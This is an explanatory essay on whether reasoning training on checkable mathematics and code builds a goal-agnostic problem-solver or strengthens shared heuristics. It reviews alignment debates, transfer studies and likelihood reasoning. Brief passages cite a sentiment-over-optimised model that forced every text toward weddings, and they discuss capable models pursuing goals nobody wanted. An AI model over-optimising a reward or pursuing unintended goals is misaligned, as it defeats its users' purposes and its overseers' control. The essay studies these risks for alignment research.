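# Observations that would distinguish a goal-agnostic reasoning engine from shared domain heuristics

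## The two hypotheses about what reasoning training teaches

After training large language models to predict text, developers now train many of them further on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer program can check. The resulting models often improve on other tasks as well. One broad explanation is that this training builds or strengthens a general problem-solver, which can work towards whatever objective it is given. The other is that it strengthens a large collection of habits, some of which happen to help in several fields. Either could explain the improvement on other tasks, so telling them apart requires more specific observations.

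### Training on answers that a program can check

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on a very large amount of text but has not yet had the further training under study. A model can answer a hard question immediately, or it can first write out its working, called a chain of thought. This working can change the answer because each new word depends on the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, which are scored, and its weights are updated to make the high-scoring attempts more likely.

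In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, on those preferences to score responses. The reward model can score any response without a reference answer, including essays and advice. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. This function compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs a set of tests on a program. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out, this removes the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them, but it works only where a check exists.

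The quantity that RLVR maximises, in the form that *DéjàQ* (2026) gives, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta}(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Here x is the problem and y is the whole response, including the chain of thought. The model in training, π_θ, assigns a probability to each possible response. The reward r is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. In the penalty term, D_KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was when this training began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) gives a simpler version with only the expected reward.

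The formula does not depend on how a response reached its answer. For a single problem, the ideal solution takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^(1/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. Correct responses therefore gain in equal proportion, whether they used a general method or a trick peculiar to that type of problem. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, similarly said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that, in theory, fine-tuning by reinforcement learning amounts to sampling from the pretrained model on condition that the reward is high. Real training need not reach this ideal, and all problems share one set of weights, so an update on one problem changes behaviour on others. The two hypotheses differ about what carries over from one problem to others. *Tulu 3* claimed little about this, reporting targeted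 improvements on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while performance on other tasks held steady.

### A search that takes its goal as an input

The engine hypothesis is that reasoning training produces general problem-solving machinery that takes the objective as an input. Its clearest statement predates today's reasoning models. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Wentworth began with the example of an acquaintance whose job, over a couple of years, had included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The man did most of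 these things only once, and did them decently, so it seems unlikely that he relied on a separate set of practised habits for each.

Wentworth argues that people and the classic search algorithms solve smaller problems and build on the results, rather than generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. For example, a program looking for a driving route from Los Angeles to Seattle works out how best to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento, San Francisco or Portland. Each smaller problem has the same form as the large one (a start, an end and a map), so the same procedure can solve it with Sacramento as the end instead of Seattle. Retargetability is this ability to use the same machinery for different goals. Wentworth's main reason to expect it in a trained system is that a search that calls itself on subproblems constantly has to accept new goals. A version with Seattle built in could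 not solve its own intermediate steps.

Searching a large map takes too long without heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look first. These rules are specialised, so a search that relies on them would seem to be specialised too. Wentworth replies that general methods for producing heuristics exist, and that the best understood is relaxation, which means ignoring some of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the original. On the road trip, if we ignore the constraint that a car must keep to the roads, the shortest path is a straight line, whose length is easy to compute for any two places. The A* algorithm adds the distance already driven to a waypoint to the straight-line distance still to go, and explores the waypoints with the lowest sum first. It therefore explores Sacramento before Phoenix, since the drive to Phoenix is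 long and ends farther from Seattle than it began. The straight line is never longer than the road, so using it as a guide cannot make the algorithm miss the shortest route. The same method works for planning a trip to the grocery store, where one can pick a time by looking only at the free slots in one's calendar, and then bring back the constraints about fuel and melting frozen food.

Wentworth argues that training would tend to find such an engine because it is compact. The fewer parameters a solution needs, the more the remaining parameters can vary without disturbing it, and the likelier training is to find it. A network trained on varied problems should therefore develop a few general components rather than many specialised ones. He counts planning as search, but treats gathering information, building models of the world and carrying out plans as separate abilities, and he says that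 no search process could solve every problem. His argument is about trained systems in general, so applying it to RLVR requires a further assumption, on which the engine hypothesis depends heavily, that mathematics and code are varied enough for training to favour general components or that pretraining had already produced them.

### Many habits, some of them widely useful

The stronger form of the heuristics hypothesis, and the one worth testing, is that RLVR makes a model use general problem-solving habits more often and at better times. These habits include restating a problem, trying small cases, checking a result against the given conditions and abandoning a stalled approach. A base model can pick them up from human writing. Mathematics, programming and the sciences share enough structure for such habits to help in all of them, so a model with enough of them would appear to have a reasoning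 engine across a wide range of tasks. Broad transfer alone is therefore not evidence against this form of the hypothesis. A weaker form, in which training teaches memorised tricks, is hard to reconcile with models' ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Efficiency favours the shared-heuristics hypothesis. In the online discussion of Wentworth's ideas, one commenter used the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish searches, and search can in principle serve any goal, but much of its speed comes from heuristics that estimate whether a move helps to win. If the goal were instead to maximise one's number of pawns, the board and rules would stay the same, but those heuristics would no longer apply and the program's table of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. The commenter thought that specialised heuristics multiply the speed of a search, so general algorithms are hopelessly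 slow by comparison, much as sorting a list by random shuffling is hopelessly slow compared with a proper sorting method. The comparison is a little unfair to Wentworth, whose search is nothing like random shuffling. But the Stockfish example does show that a system can contain a real search and still lose most of its competence when the goal changes.

On the AXRP podcast, Pope argued that competence in a domain requires data from that domain. He pointed out that the scientists who worked out the gene-editing tool CRISPR did not go on to derive molecular nanotechnology from it. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that one can become more skilled at dealing with data from new domains. Pope agreed, but maintained that the data are still necessary. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because skill at learning from unfamiliar data is itself very general. The remaining dispute is over how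 much of a model's competence that skill accounts for.

The heuristics hypothesis also covers goals, drawing on shard theory, which Pope developed with Alex Turner. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes human values as influences on decision-making, called shards, that are formed by reinforcement events and activated by particular contexts. When a person tells a joke and sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell the joke. According to *shard theory*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, reinforcement in neural networks strengthens the circuits behind a shard, so that similar inputs trigger it more readily.

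Turner's example of an agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin shows why this matters for competence. The reward strengthens the agent's recognition of trash, its tendency to move towards it and the movement that picks it up all at once, so the skill and the inclination towards a tidy room grow together. Turner's example is not about language models, but if the same holds for reasoning training, a habit of working towards one checkable answer would be both a skill and a preference in the same circuitry. The habit should then also appear where nobody wanted a single answer.

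Pope sees the strong context-dependence of current language models' values as evidence for shard theory. He contrasts these models with one that was over-optimised for positive sentiment and kept steering text towards wedding parties. When it could not find a way to do so, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party. Pope takes the story to show how useless a text model with one fixed goal would be. But Filan remarked that steering every conversation towards weddings takes some flexibility, because the problem is different each time. On that reading, the story fits the engine hypothesis at least as well, because the model was applying general skill to an absurd goal.

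A more basic weakness of shard theory is that it has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, although researchers have since looked for such influences in a maze-solving network. The theory also still includes planning. It usually describes shards as influencing a shared planner by "bidding" for the kinds of plans that reinforcement has favoured. A planner used by a juice shard at one moment and a friendship shard at the next would be fairly neutral about goals. The theory therefore supports the claim that values come along with habits better than it supports the claim that no general machinery exists.

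### Positions in between

Wentworth's earlier proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that a trained network contains a retargetable search and that its internal concepts include something close to what people want the system to pursue. Researchers with good enough tools for reading a network's internals could then locate both and set the concept as the goal of the search. The argument that followed is useful because both sides ended up somewhere between the pure hypotheses.

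Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people care about would contain such a search. A model cannot compare 10^100 plans using 10^15 arithmetic operations. It might well compare ten plans, or a million, and pick the best, but then most of the work is coming up with good plans to compare. Changing the goal used in the final comparison would not change the process that proposes the plans. Wentworth answered with relaxation, and added that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination on a map, and a person who is short of time does well to fix the time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

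This middle position has limits. Straight-line distance still works as a heuristic when the destination changes, but it is useless to a traveller who wants the most scenic road, because a short route has no special merit for that goal. The method of relaxation might still produce a new heuristic for that traveller. Neutrality about goals is therefore a matter of degree, and a method for generating heuristics can be more neutral than any heuristic it generates.

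Shah then asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind. In the first, the network is simply a search for one built-in goal, and Shah argued that training would fill it with shortcuts that serve only that goal. In the second, the search is a subroutine, and other parts of the network choose subgoals, turn them into problem specifications and call the routine. Wentworth had roughly the second in mind, except that he thought the search itself would choose many of the subgoals, and he explained that one would retarget only the outermost call. Shah found this plausible and granted that his earlier argument, that search takes too much computation compared with heuristics, did not clearly apply to it. He still expected systems to be much more tuned to their training domains, with search playing a cursory role. They also disagreed about whether someone with full access to an adult's brain could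 easily retarget that person's search. Shah thought not, while Wentworth thought one basically could, though the result would be quite different from a normal human.

Under the subroutine design, a model's outputs alone may not distinguish the two hypotheses. A model could contain a neutral search even if the parts that write its problem specifications were trained only on mathematics. Given an unfamiliar objective, those parts may specify it incorrectly, and the model will fail even though the search could have handled it. Its outputs would then look like those of a model that had learned only a collection of habits. There does seem to be some separation between what a model is about to do and how it does it, since *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports an internal encoding of upcoming subgoals that can trigger the same step in a different programming language.

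### Generality and goal-neutrality

The discussion so far has conflated generality and goal-neutrality, but a skill can have either without the other. A skill is general to the extent that it helps across many domains. It is goal-neutral to the extent that it works equally well for any objective, including objectives unlike those that training rewarded.

| | Works for many goals | Works only for goals like those in training |
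|---|---|---|
| **Helps in one domain** | Straight-line distance on a road map: a guide to any destination, and no help in moderating a debate | Stockfish's endgame tables: they cover only chess, and only its normal result |
| **Helps in many domains** | Wentworth's general-purpose search | A habit of settling on the one answer that a checker will accept: useful in mathematics, code and physics, and a hindrance in an open-ended essay |

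The engine hypothesis places the main product of reasoning training in the lower left cell. The heuristics hypothesis spreads it over the other three and, in its strongest form, expects a good deal in the lower right. Training a model on mathematics and then testing it on chemistry questions changes the domain, but the objective is still to give the correct answer. A good result therefore shows generality but does not distinguish between the two lower cells. A test of goal-neutrality has to keep the domain and change the objective, as in the chess example with the pawns. The competence that remains after this change is the model's redirectability, and the predictions in the next section depend on distinguishing it from transfer between domains.

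The answer matters because it affects how a trained model could go wrong. If competence is goal-neutral, a model can remain capable while pursuing goals nobody wanted. This possibility underlies the claim that capabilities generalise farther than alignment. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of that debate, presents the case for the claim by analogy with human evolution, then argues that the analogy is not very good. If learned skills carry values with them, the two tend to change together, and a model that lost its good values in unfamiliar situations would probably lose some of its skill there too. Pope expects alignment to generalise much further than capabilities. He points out that nobody knows which proteins would start off molecular nanotechnology, whereas everybody knows that the resulting factory should not take people apart. But a model may know what people would approve of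 and still not act on it, so his comparison does not settle the matter. Goal-neutral competence would have one advantage, since Wentworth's retargeting proposal depends on it.

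## What each hypothesis predicts, and how much an observation can show

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly, by dividing the observation's probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. To use invented numbers, suppose a model trained on mathematics has a 0.95 probability of also improving at programming under the engine hypothesis, and 0.80 under the heuristics hypothesis. Seeing the improvement gives a ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Now suppose we keep the domain but reverse the objective, and the model has a 0.8 probability of full competence under the engine hypothesis and 0.2 under the heuristics hypothesis. Seeing full competence gives a ratio of 4.

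We update by multiplying our prior odds by the ratio. Someone who starts at even odds would give the engine hypothesis a probability of about 54% after the programming result and 80% after the reversed objective. A failure to transfer would be much more informative than a success, because its ratio is 0.05/0.20, or 4 to 1 in favour of heuristics. But transfer is likely under both hypotheses, so this kind of experiment seldom produces a failure.

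Each repetition of the experiment in another domain adds less evidence than the first, because the results are not independent. Ten independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would give a combined ratio of about 6. But the invented figure of 0.80 could be an average over two versions of the heuristics hypothesis. The version with broad habits has five-sixths of the weight and gives transfer a probability of 0.9. The version with narrow tricks has the remaining sixth and gives transfer a probability of 0.3. Once the model has improved at programming, the broad version has about 94% of the weight. The heuristics hypothesis then gives the next success a probability of 0.86, and the ratio drops to 1.1.

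Under the same rule, a hypothesis that leaves room for failure gains less support from a success. If supporters of the engine hypothesis allow in advance a 40% chance that the model will misunderstand a reversed objective and therefore fail, their probability of full competence falls from 0.8 to 0.48. A success then gives a ratio of 2.4 instead of 4, and a failure counts against them less. They cannot use 0.8 if the model succeeds and then cite the misunderstanding if it fails.

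### How transfer can arise without an engine

The 0.80 for heuristics allows for the habits that mathematics and programming share. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give a mathematical model in which transfer needs only a change in how often a language model chooses strategies it already has. In their model, a response to a problem x consists of a strategy z, drawn from a finite library, and then an answer y:

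$$\pi_{\theta,w}(z,y\mid x)=\pi_{\theta}(z\mid x)\,\pi_{w}(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of choosing the strategy, and the second is the probability of giving that answer once the strategy is chosen. The chance of solving a problem is the sum, over its valid strategies, of the probability of choosing each strategy times the probability of executing it correctly.

Training on one problem affects another to the extent that the network represents them similarly. If φ(x) is the list of numbers that represents problem x, then the overlap between a target problem x′ and a training problem x_i is

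$$c(x',x_i)=\frac{\langle\phi(x'),\phi(x_i)\rangle}{\|\phi(x_i)\|^{2}}$$

The numerator is large when the two representations point in the same direction and zero when they are at right angles. The denominator rescales it so that every problem has an overlap of 1 with itself. Suppose training makes a strategy four times as likely on one training problem. The overlap between that problem and the target acts as an exponent, so the strategy's weight on the target quadruples if the overlap is 1, doubles if it is 0.5, and stays the same if it is 0. The probabilities on the target are then rescaled to sum to 1.

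To find where long training leads, add up each strategy's overlaps between the target and all the training problems on which that strategy is valid. Call the strategies with the highest total S(x′). In the limit, the trained model never uses any other strategy on the target, and it keeps the base model's relative preferences among those in S(x′):

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(z\mid x')=\frac{\pi_{0}(z\mid x')}{\sum_{k\in S(x')}\pi_{0}(k\mid x')}\quad\text{for } z\in S(x')$$

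In other words, the trained policy is the base policy conditioned on the strategies that training supported best.

For example, suppose a target task has three strategies. The base model reduces the problem to algebra with probability 0.2, tries small cases with probability 0.3 and recalls a known fact with probability 0.5. It executes all three perfectly, so a response succeeds whenever its strategy is valid. Training on mathematics supports algebra and small cases equally, and supports recall less, so the probability of recall falls to 0 and the other two rise to 0.4 and 0.6.

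| Valid on the target task | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only algebra | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only small cases | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Only recall | 0.5 | 0 |
| Small cases and recall | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The model has learned nothing about the target task in any of these cases. If only algebra is valid, success doubles in a domain that training did not cover, and an experimenter could easily mistake this for better general problem-solving. The same training destroys the model's ability if only recall is valid.

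The result depends on strong assumptions. The representations φ must stay fixed during training, although real training changes them. The training problems' representations must be at right angles. Cheng and colleagues can relax this to linear independence, but even that needs at least as many dimensions as there are problems. Within valid strategies, a linear function of the representations must be able to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Training must run to convergence, and the penalty for moving away from the base model must shrink towards zero without reaching it. With no penalty, the model would collapse onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start. Invalid strategies must earn no reward even when they happen to give the right answer, whereas a real checker would reward them. To calculate success on the target, Cheng and colleagues also assume that training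 does not change execution there.

The model has a fixed library and unchanged execution, which exclude an engine from the start, so it cannot be evidence that real networks lack one. It does show that broad transfer is possible without an engine, which is enough to justify a fairly high probability of transfer under the heuristics hypothesis.

### What training did to the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues built their model to explain changes they had seen in real responses. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had used in an earlier study of transfer. They then collected responses to 240 questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 responses per question from before this training and 16 from after it. Another language model described each response's reasoning route, the strategy used to reach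 its conclusion, and grouped responses that shared a route. Its input did not show whether a response came from before or after training.

After training, the mean number of routes per question fell by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78), from 3.24 to 2.66. For example, one programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers at least x places apart in a list. Before training, eight of the 16 responses used binary search on a sorted list, six compared pairs of positions with nested loops, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 used binary search. The two-stage model predicts this kind of narrowing, but a general problem-solver that had found the fastest method would also stick to it, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

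Also, 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses (12.7%) used a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. For example, on a question about finding where one pattern occurs within a given distance of another, all 16 base responses compared the positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

Sixteen responses are too few to show that such a route is new. If the base model takes a route 5% of the time, 16 responses have a 44% chance of missing it, and they still have a 5% chance of missing a route that it takes 17% of the time. A second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some routes missing from the first. A standard estimate of the chance that the next response takes an unseen route is the share of responses so far whose route appeared only once. If a typical question had one such response among its 16, that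 chance would be about 6% even without training, which is half of the 12.7%. Labelling errors that split one route into two would raise the figure. In the example, binary search was not new to the base model, which had used it in half of its responses to the other question.

A model often solves problems in a large sample of attempts that it fails in a smaller one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school word problems that a small mathematics model got wrong in its default response before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts. Even 1,024 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.29% per attempt. On BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model solved 34 of 100 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts before training and 51 afterwards. They prove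 that reweighting a fixed library can produce such a gain by making very rare successes common enough to appear.

They also gave the same mathematics training to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, and on several tasks outside mathematics its scores moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's:

| Benchmark | Qwen, before and after (%) | Gemma, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
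| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

If mathematics training installed an engine, we would expect it to help both Gemma and Qwen. The two-stage model can explain the difference between them, because they start with different preferences and represent the tasks differently. But without measured overlaps, it could have explained similar shifts just as easily. A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that Gemma may have had little to transfer. It had already been through instruction training, and it gained only 2 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, compared with Qwen's 12.

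In one of Qwen's failures on ToolUse, the prompt asked for facts about axolotls. The base model correctly made a single tool call. The trained model made the same call but continued after the task was finished, simulating further interaction and repeating the call, which made its response wrong. Training seems to have strengthened a habit of continuing, which then appeared where it was unwanted, but a single case cannot show how common such failures are.

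### When training improves or builds strategies

Experiments can directly test two of the model's simplifications, unchanged execution and a fixed library. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles in which unfamiliar symbols replaced the numbers. Each puzzle gave either the starting number or the result and asked for the other. One version learned to work forwards through the steps, another learned to work backwards, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles then raised the third version's accuracy on such puzzles from 47.0% to 95.7%. Most of the gain came from learning which method suited which puzzle, which took only about 40 training steps.

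Execution also improved. The version that could only work backwards had no choice of method, yet its accuracy at finding the starting number rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. There was no such improvement when it trained only on puzzles up to the length of those it had first learned from. When asked for the result instead, the same version stayed at about 12%, although doing the steps in order would have worked. A general reasoning engine should have found that method, so this is some evidence against one, but only in a small model that had learned just one way of working.

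How well a strategy works depends partly on the model executing it. In *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026), three language models executed the same written strategies for 300 problems. Using the strategy that a trained scorer ranked highest, instead of the one it ranked lowest, raised success from 55.5% to 59.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 17.7% to 20.8% for the weaker Llama-3.2-3B. A change in transfer could therefore come from better execution, even when the choice of strategy stays the same.

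*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the fixed library. The researchers trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. They then rewarded it for reducing a string to a target symbol, and limited the length of its responses so that it could not solve the harder problems one step at a time. At the two hardest levels, the network solved nothing in 1,024 attempts before this training, but afterwards it solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, so if the rules allowed "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", it would rewrite "bae" directly as "a".

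Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After training, it correctly applied one shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, although nobody had demonstrated that shortcut and no training problem had required it. In these settings, training did more than choose among complete strategies that the model already had. But this depended on what the models had seen earlier. The small network reliably developed shortcuts only if its pretraining contained chains of reductions, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned to link puzzles together only if it had already seen short examples of linked puzzles. The circuit experiment shows that training can build new skills, but its objective never changed, so it doesn't show whether those skills would serve another goal.

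### Deriving the predictions

Testing for an engine with essays, advice and other unverifiable tasks changes the domain and the objective at once, so poor performance could mean that the model's skills are too narrow or too closely tied to checkable answers. A useful measure is the transfer ratio, the gain on a domain from training elsewhere divided by the gain from training on that domain with the same budget. If training elsewhere adds 3 points and training on the domain adds 10, the ratio is 0.3. The engine hypothesis predicts fairly similar ratios for checkable and unverifiable tasks, provided the model has the knowledge each requires.

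Evidence about format and length is easier to collect but harder to interpret. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of that gain. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the base model's preferred token (a word or piece of a word) with the trained model's, as it wrote, wherever the two differed. This affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain, but nearly doubled response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

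The word "Alright" contains no method, so whatever it brought out must already have been in the base model. Both hypotheses can explain this, since the word could cue a set of habits or switch on an engine built during pretraining. Length is ambiguous too, because a search also needs room to try things. A more informative test would allow both models the same amount of text and check whether the trained model's advantage persists on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

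Model size is also an uncertain test. Larger models might contain more general machinery, but they might equally contain more habits and select among them better. Wentworth's argument that training favours compact solutions could even suggest that small models need a shared engine more, because they have less room for specialised parts. An increase in transfer with size therefore does little to distinguish the hypotheses unless redirectability also increases.

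The two hypotheses' predictions differ most for new objectives. In the two-stage model, the objective is part of the problem, so changing one clause of a familiar problem may barely change its representation. The overlap with the training problems then stays high, and the model favors the same strategies as before. If the new objective requires a different strategy, success can fall to zero, as it did in the example when only recall was valid. A goal-agnostic engine would do well under the same conditions.

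A test of this kind must not let the model solve the old problem and then invert the answer. A model that knows the right answer can easily give a wrong one on request, which shows little about whether its skills are goal-neutral. The earlier chess example is better because the model cannot work out the best move for keeping pawns from the best move for winning. Tests that retrain the model need a similar safeguard. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned to choose between its existing methods in about 40 steps, so a model that adapts quickly may only be switching to a method it already had. Retraining on some types of problem would be stronger evidence if it restored competence on types it left out.

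| Observation | Engine hypothesis predicts | Heuristics hypothesis predicts | Bears on | How a flexible version could absorb the opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unverifiable tasks** | Gains wherever working through a problem helps, with transfer ratios close to those for checkable tasks | Gains on tasks that resemble mathematics or code; losses where a habit such as settling on one answer gets in the way | Generality; goal-neutrality only in part, since domain and objective change together | Engine: the model lacks the knowledge or taste the task needs. Heuristics: planning and revising help with essays too |
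| **Output format** | Gains survive unfamiliar templates and openings | Gains shrink when the cues from training are missing | Generality | Engine: a cue switches the engine on. Heuristics: the content of a problem can trigger habits without the usual format |
| **Output length** | The trained model keeps an advantage at equal length and writes more when a problem needs more steps | Much of the advantage disappears at equal length, and long responses appear even on easy tasks | Generality | Engine: search needs room. Heuristics: good habits can save text, including a habit of stopping early |
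| **Model size** | Both transfer to distant domains and redirectability rise with size | Transfer rises mainly between similar domains, and redirectability changes little | Generality if the test measures transfer; goal-neutrality if it measures redirectability | Engine: small models may already have a compact engine. Heuristics: larger models have more habits, some of which serve many goals |
| **New objective in words** | Nearly full competence, even when the old strategies no longer work | Competence falls as the objective moves away from those that training rewarded, and old habits intrude | Goal-neutrality | Engine: the model misunderstood the objective. Heuristics: the old habits also serve the new goal, or the model inverted an old answer |
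| **New objective by further training** | A little retraining restores competence, including on problem types that it left out | Competence returns mainly on the types in the retraining data | Goal-neutrality | Engine: retraining damaged the machinery. Heuristics: the omitted types needed strategies that the model already had |

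## Transfer to tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically

The engine hypothesis predicts that training on mathematics will help about as much with an essay as with a physics problem, provided the model knows enough about the subject. Few studies test this directly, because most tests outside the training domain, such as logic puzzles, still have an answer key. Questions about law, medicine and finance can involve ambiguous documents and conflicting evidence, but benchmarks usually present them in a form that a program can mark, such as multiple choice. Good results on puzzles or medical questions therefore don't show that the engine is goal-agnostic. Testing that requires tasks without an answer key, such as writing an essay or advising someone about a career.

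### Mathematics training and other questions with answer keys

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics. They sorted their benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical questions) and "non-reasoning" tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or following instructions. Even the non-reasoning benchmarks had answers that a program could mark, and accuracy was the score throughout. To measure transfer, they first averaged the relative gains within each group g:

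$$G_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b\in g}\left(\frac{t_b}{u_b}-1\right)$$

Here n_g is the number of benchmarks in the group, t_b is the trained model's score on benchmark b, and u_b is the base model's score. The transferability index compares this average with the one for mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 50 means that scores in the group rose half as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics. The transfer ratio defined earlier instead measures how much of the gain from training on the target domain a model can get by training elsewhere. A group can have a low index because the base model was already good at it, even if training on that group would not have raised scores any further.

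Models trained by reinforcement learning had consistently higher indices than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. Huan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's long solutions raised the average mathematics score from 27.7% to 49.8% but lowered the non-reasoning average from 45.7% to 21.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics average to 53.8% and the non-reasoning average to 53.2%. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics while becoming much worse at following instructions, so improving mathematical skill does not automatically produce the transfer seen after reinforcement learning.

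For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the index was 79.6 for other reasoning tasks and 29.3 for non-reasoning tasks. Each figure depends heavily on one benchmark where the base model did badly. For non-reasoning tasks, that benchmark is CoQA, which tests answering questions about a passage. The CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%, while the score on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 69.2% to 70.0%, a relative gain of 1%. Without CoQA, the non-reasoning index falls to about 5.

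Removing the planning benchmark ACPBench similarly lowers the other index, to about 15. The ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% in this experiment, but only from 54.3% to 66.1% in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' later run with the same base model and problems. The trained model's scores are close in the two studies, but the untrained model's differ by more than 40 points, so most of the apparent jump probably comes from how each study prompted or marked the base model. The experiment did show transfer to other checkable tasks, but much less than the indices suggest.

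### Law, medicine and finance

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models with the models they were built from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning (including medical, legal and financial questions). On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

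Individual results varied widely around these averages, from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 30 in trained domains, and from a loss of 28 to a gain of 24 in the others. The medians were about +1.7 and −2.5. Eight of the 18 models lost accuracy even in the domains they had trained on, which suggests that some of the comparisons reflect a poor training recipe or mismatched prompting more than transfer. The pattern is clearer in the models trained on mathematics, code or both, which gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 on knowledge-intensive questions.

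Because the 18 models differed in data, algorithm and starting point, Hu and colleagues trained three more models themselves. They started each from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and trained it on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 3.13 points and lowered the overall score elsewhere by 1.81 points. Programming scores rose, so the loss came from the knowledge-intensive questions.

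Within that group, most of the loss came from finance. The mathematics-trained model's score on FinBench, a set of financial problems, fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. Its LegalBench score barely changed, from 58.6% to 58.5%. One medical benchmark rose by 2 points and another fell by almost 3. These results are too mixed to conclude that training on mathematics damages loosely structured reasoning in general.

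Training on knowledge-intensive questions did not improve accuracy on them either. The model trained on them fell even further on FinBench, to 41.4%, and ended significantly below its starting accuracy across the domain. A transfer ratio is not meaningful here because its denominator is negative. If 40,000 relevant problems could not improve the model, the failure of mathematics training to do so is weak evidence about whether mathematical skill is general. The starting model had also been trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so any general reasoning mechanism might have been in place before the experiment began.

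Hu and colleagues explain their results by the similarity of reasoning patterns. They sampled up to 100 tasks from each benchmark, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve them, and had GPT-4o label every step with one of eight types, such as planning, carrying out a step or verifying a result. If p_i and q_i are the shares of steps of type i in two domains, the Jeffreys divergence between the domains is

$$J(P,Q)=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

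The divergence between two domains is zero when they use the same mix of steps and grows as the mixes become less similar. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive reasoning, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive reasoning. The heuristics hypothesis predicts more transfer between more similar domains, and the transfer between mathematics and code is consistent with that.

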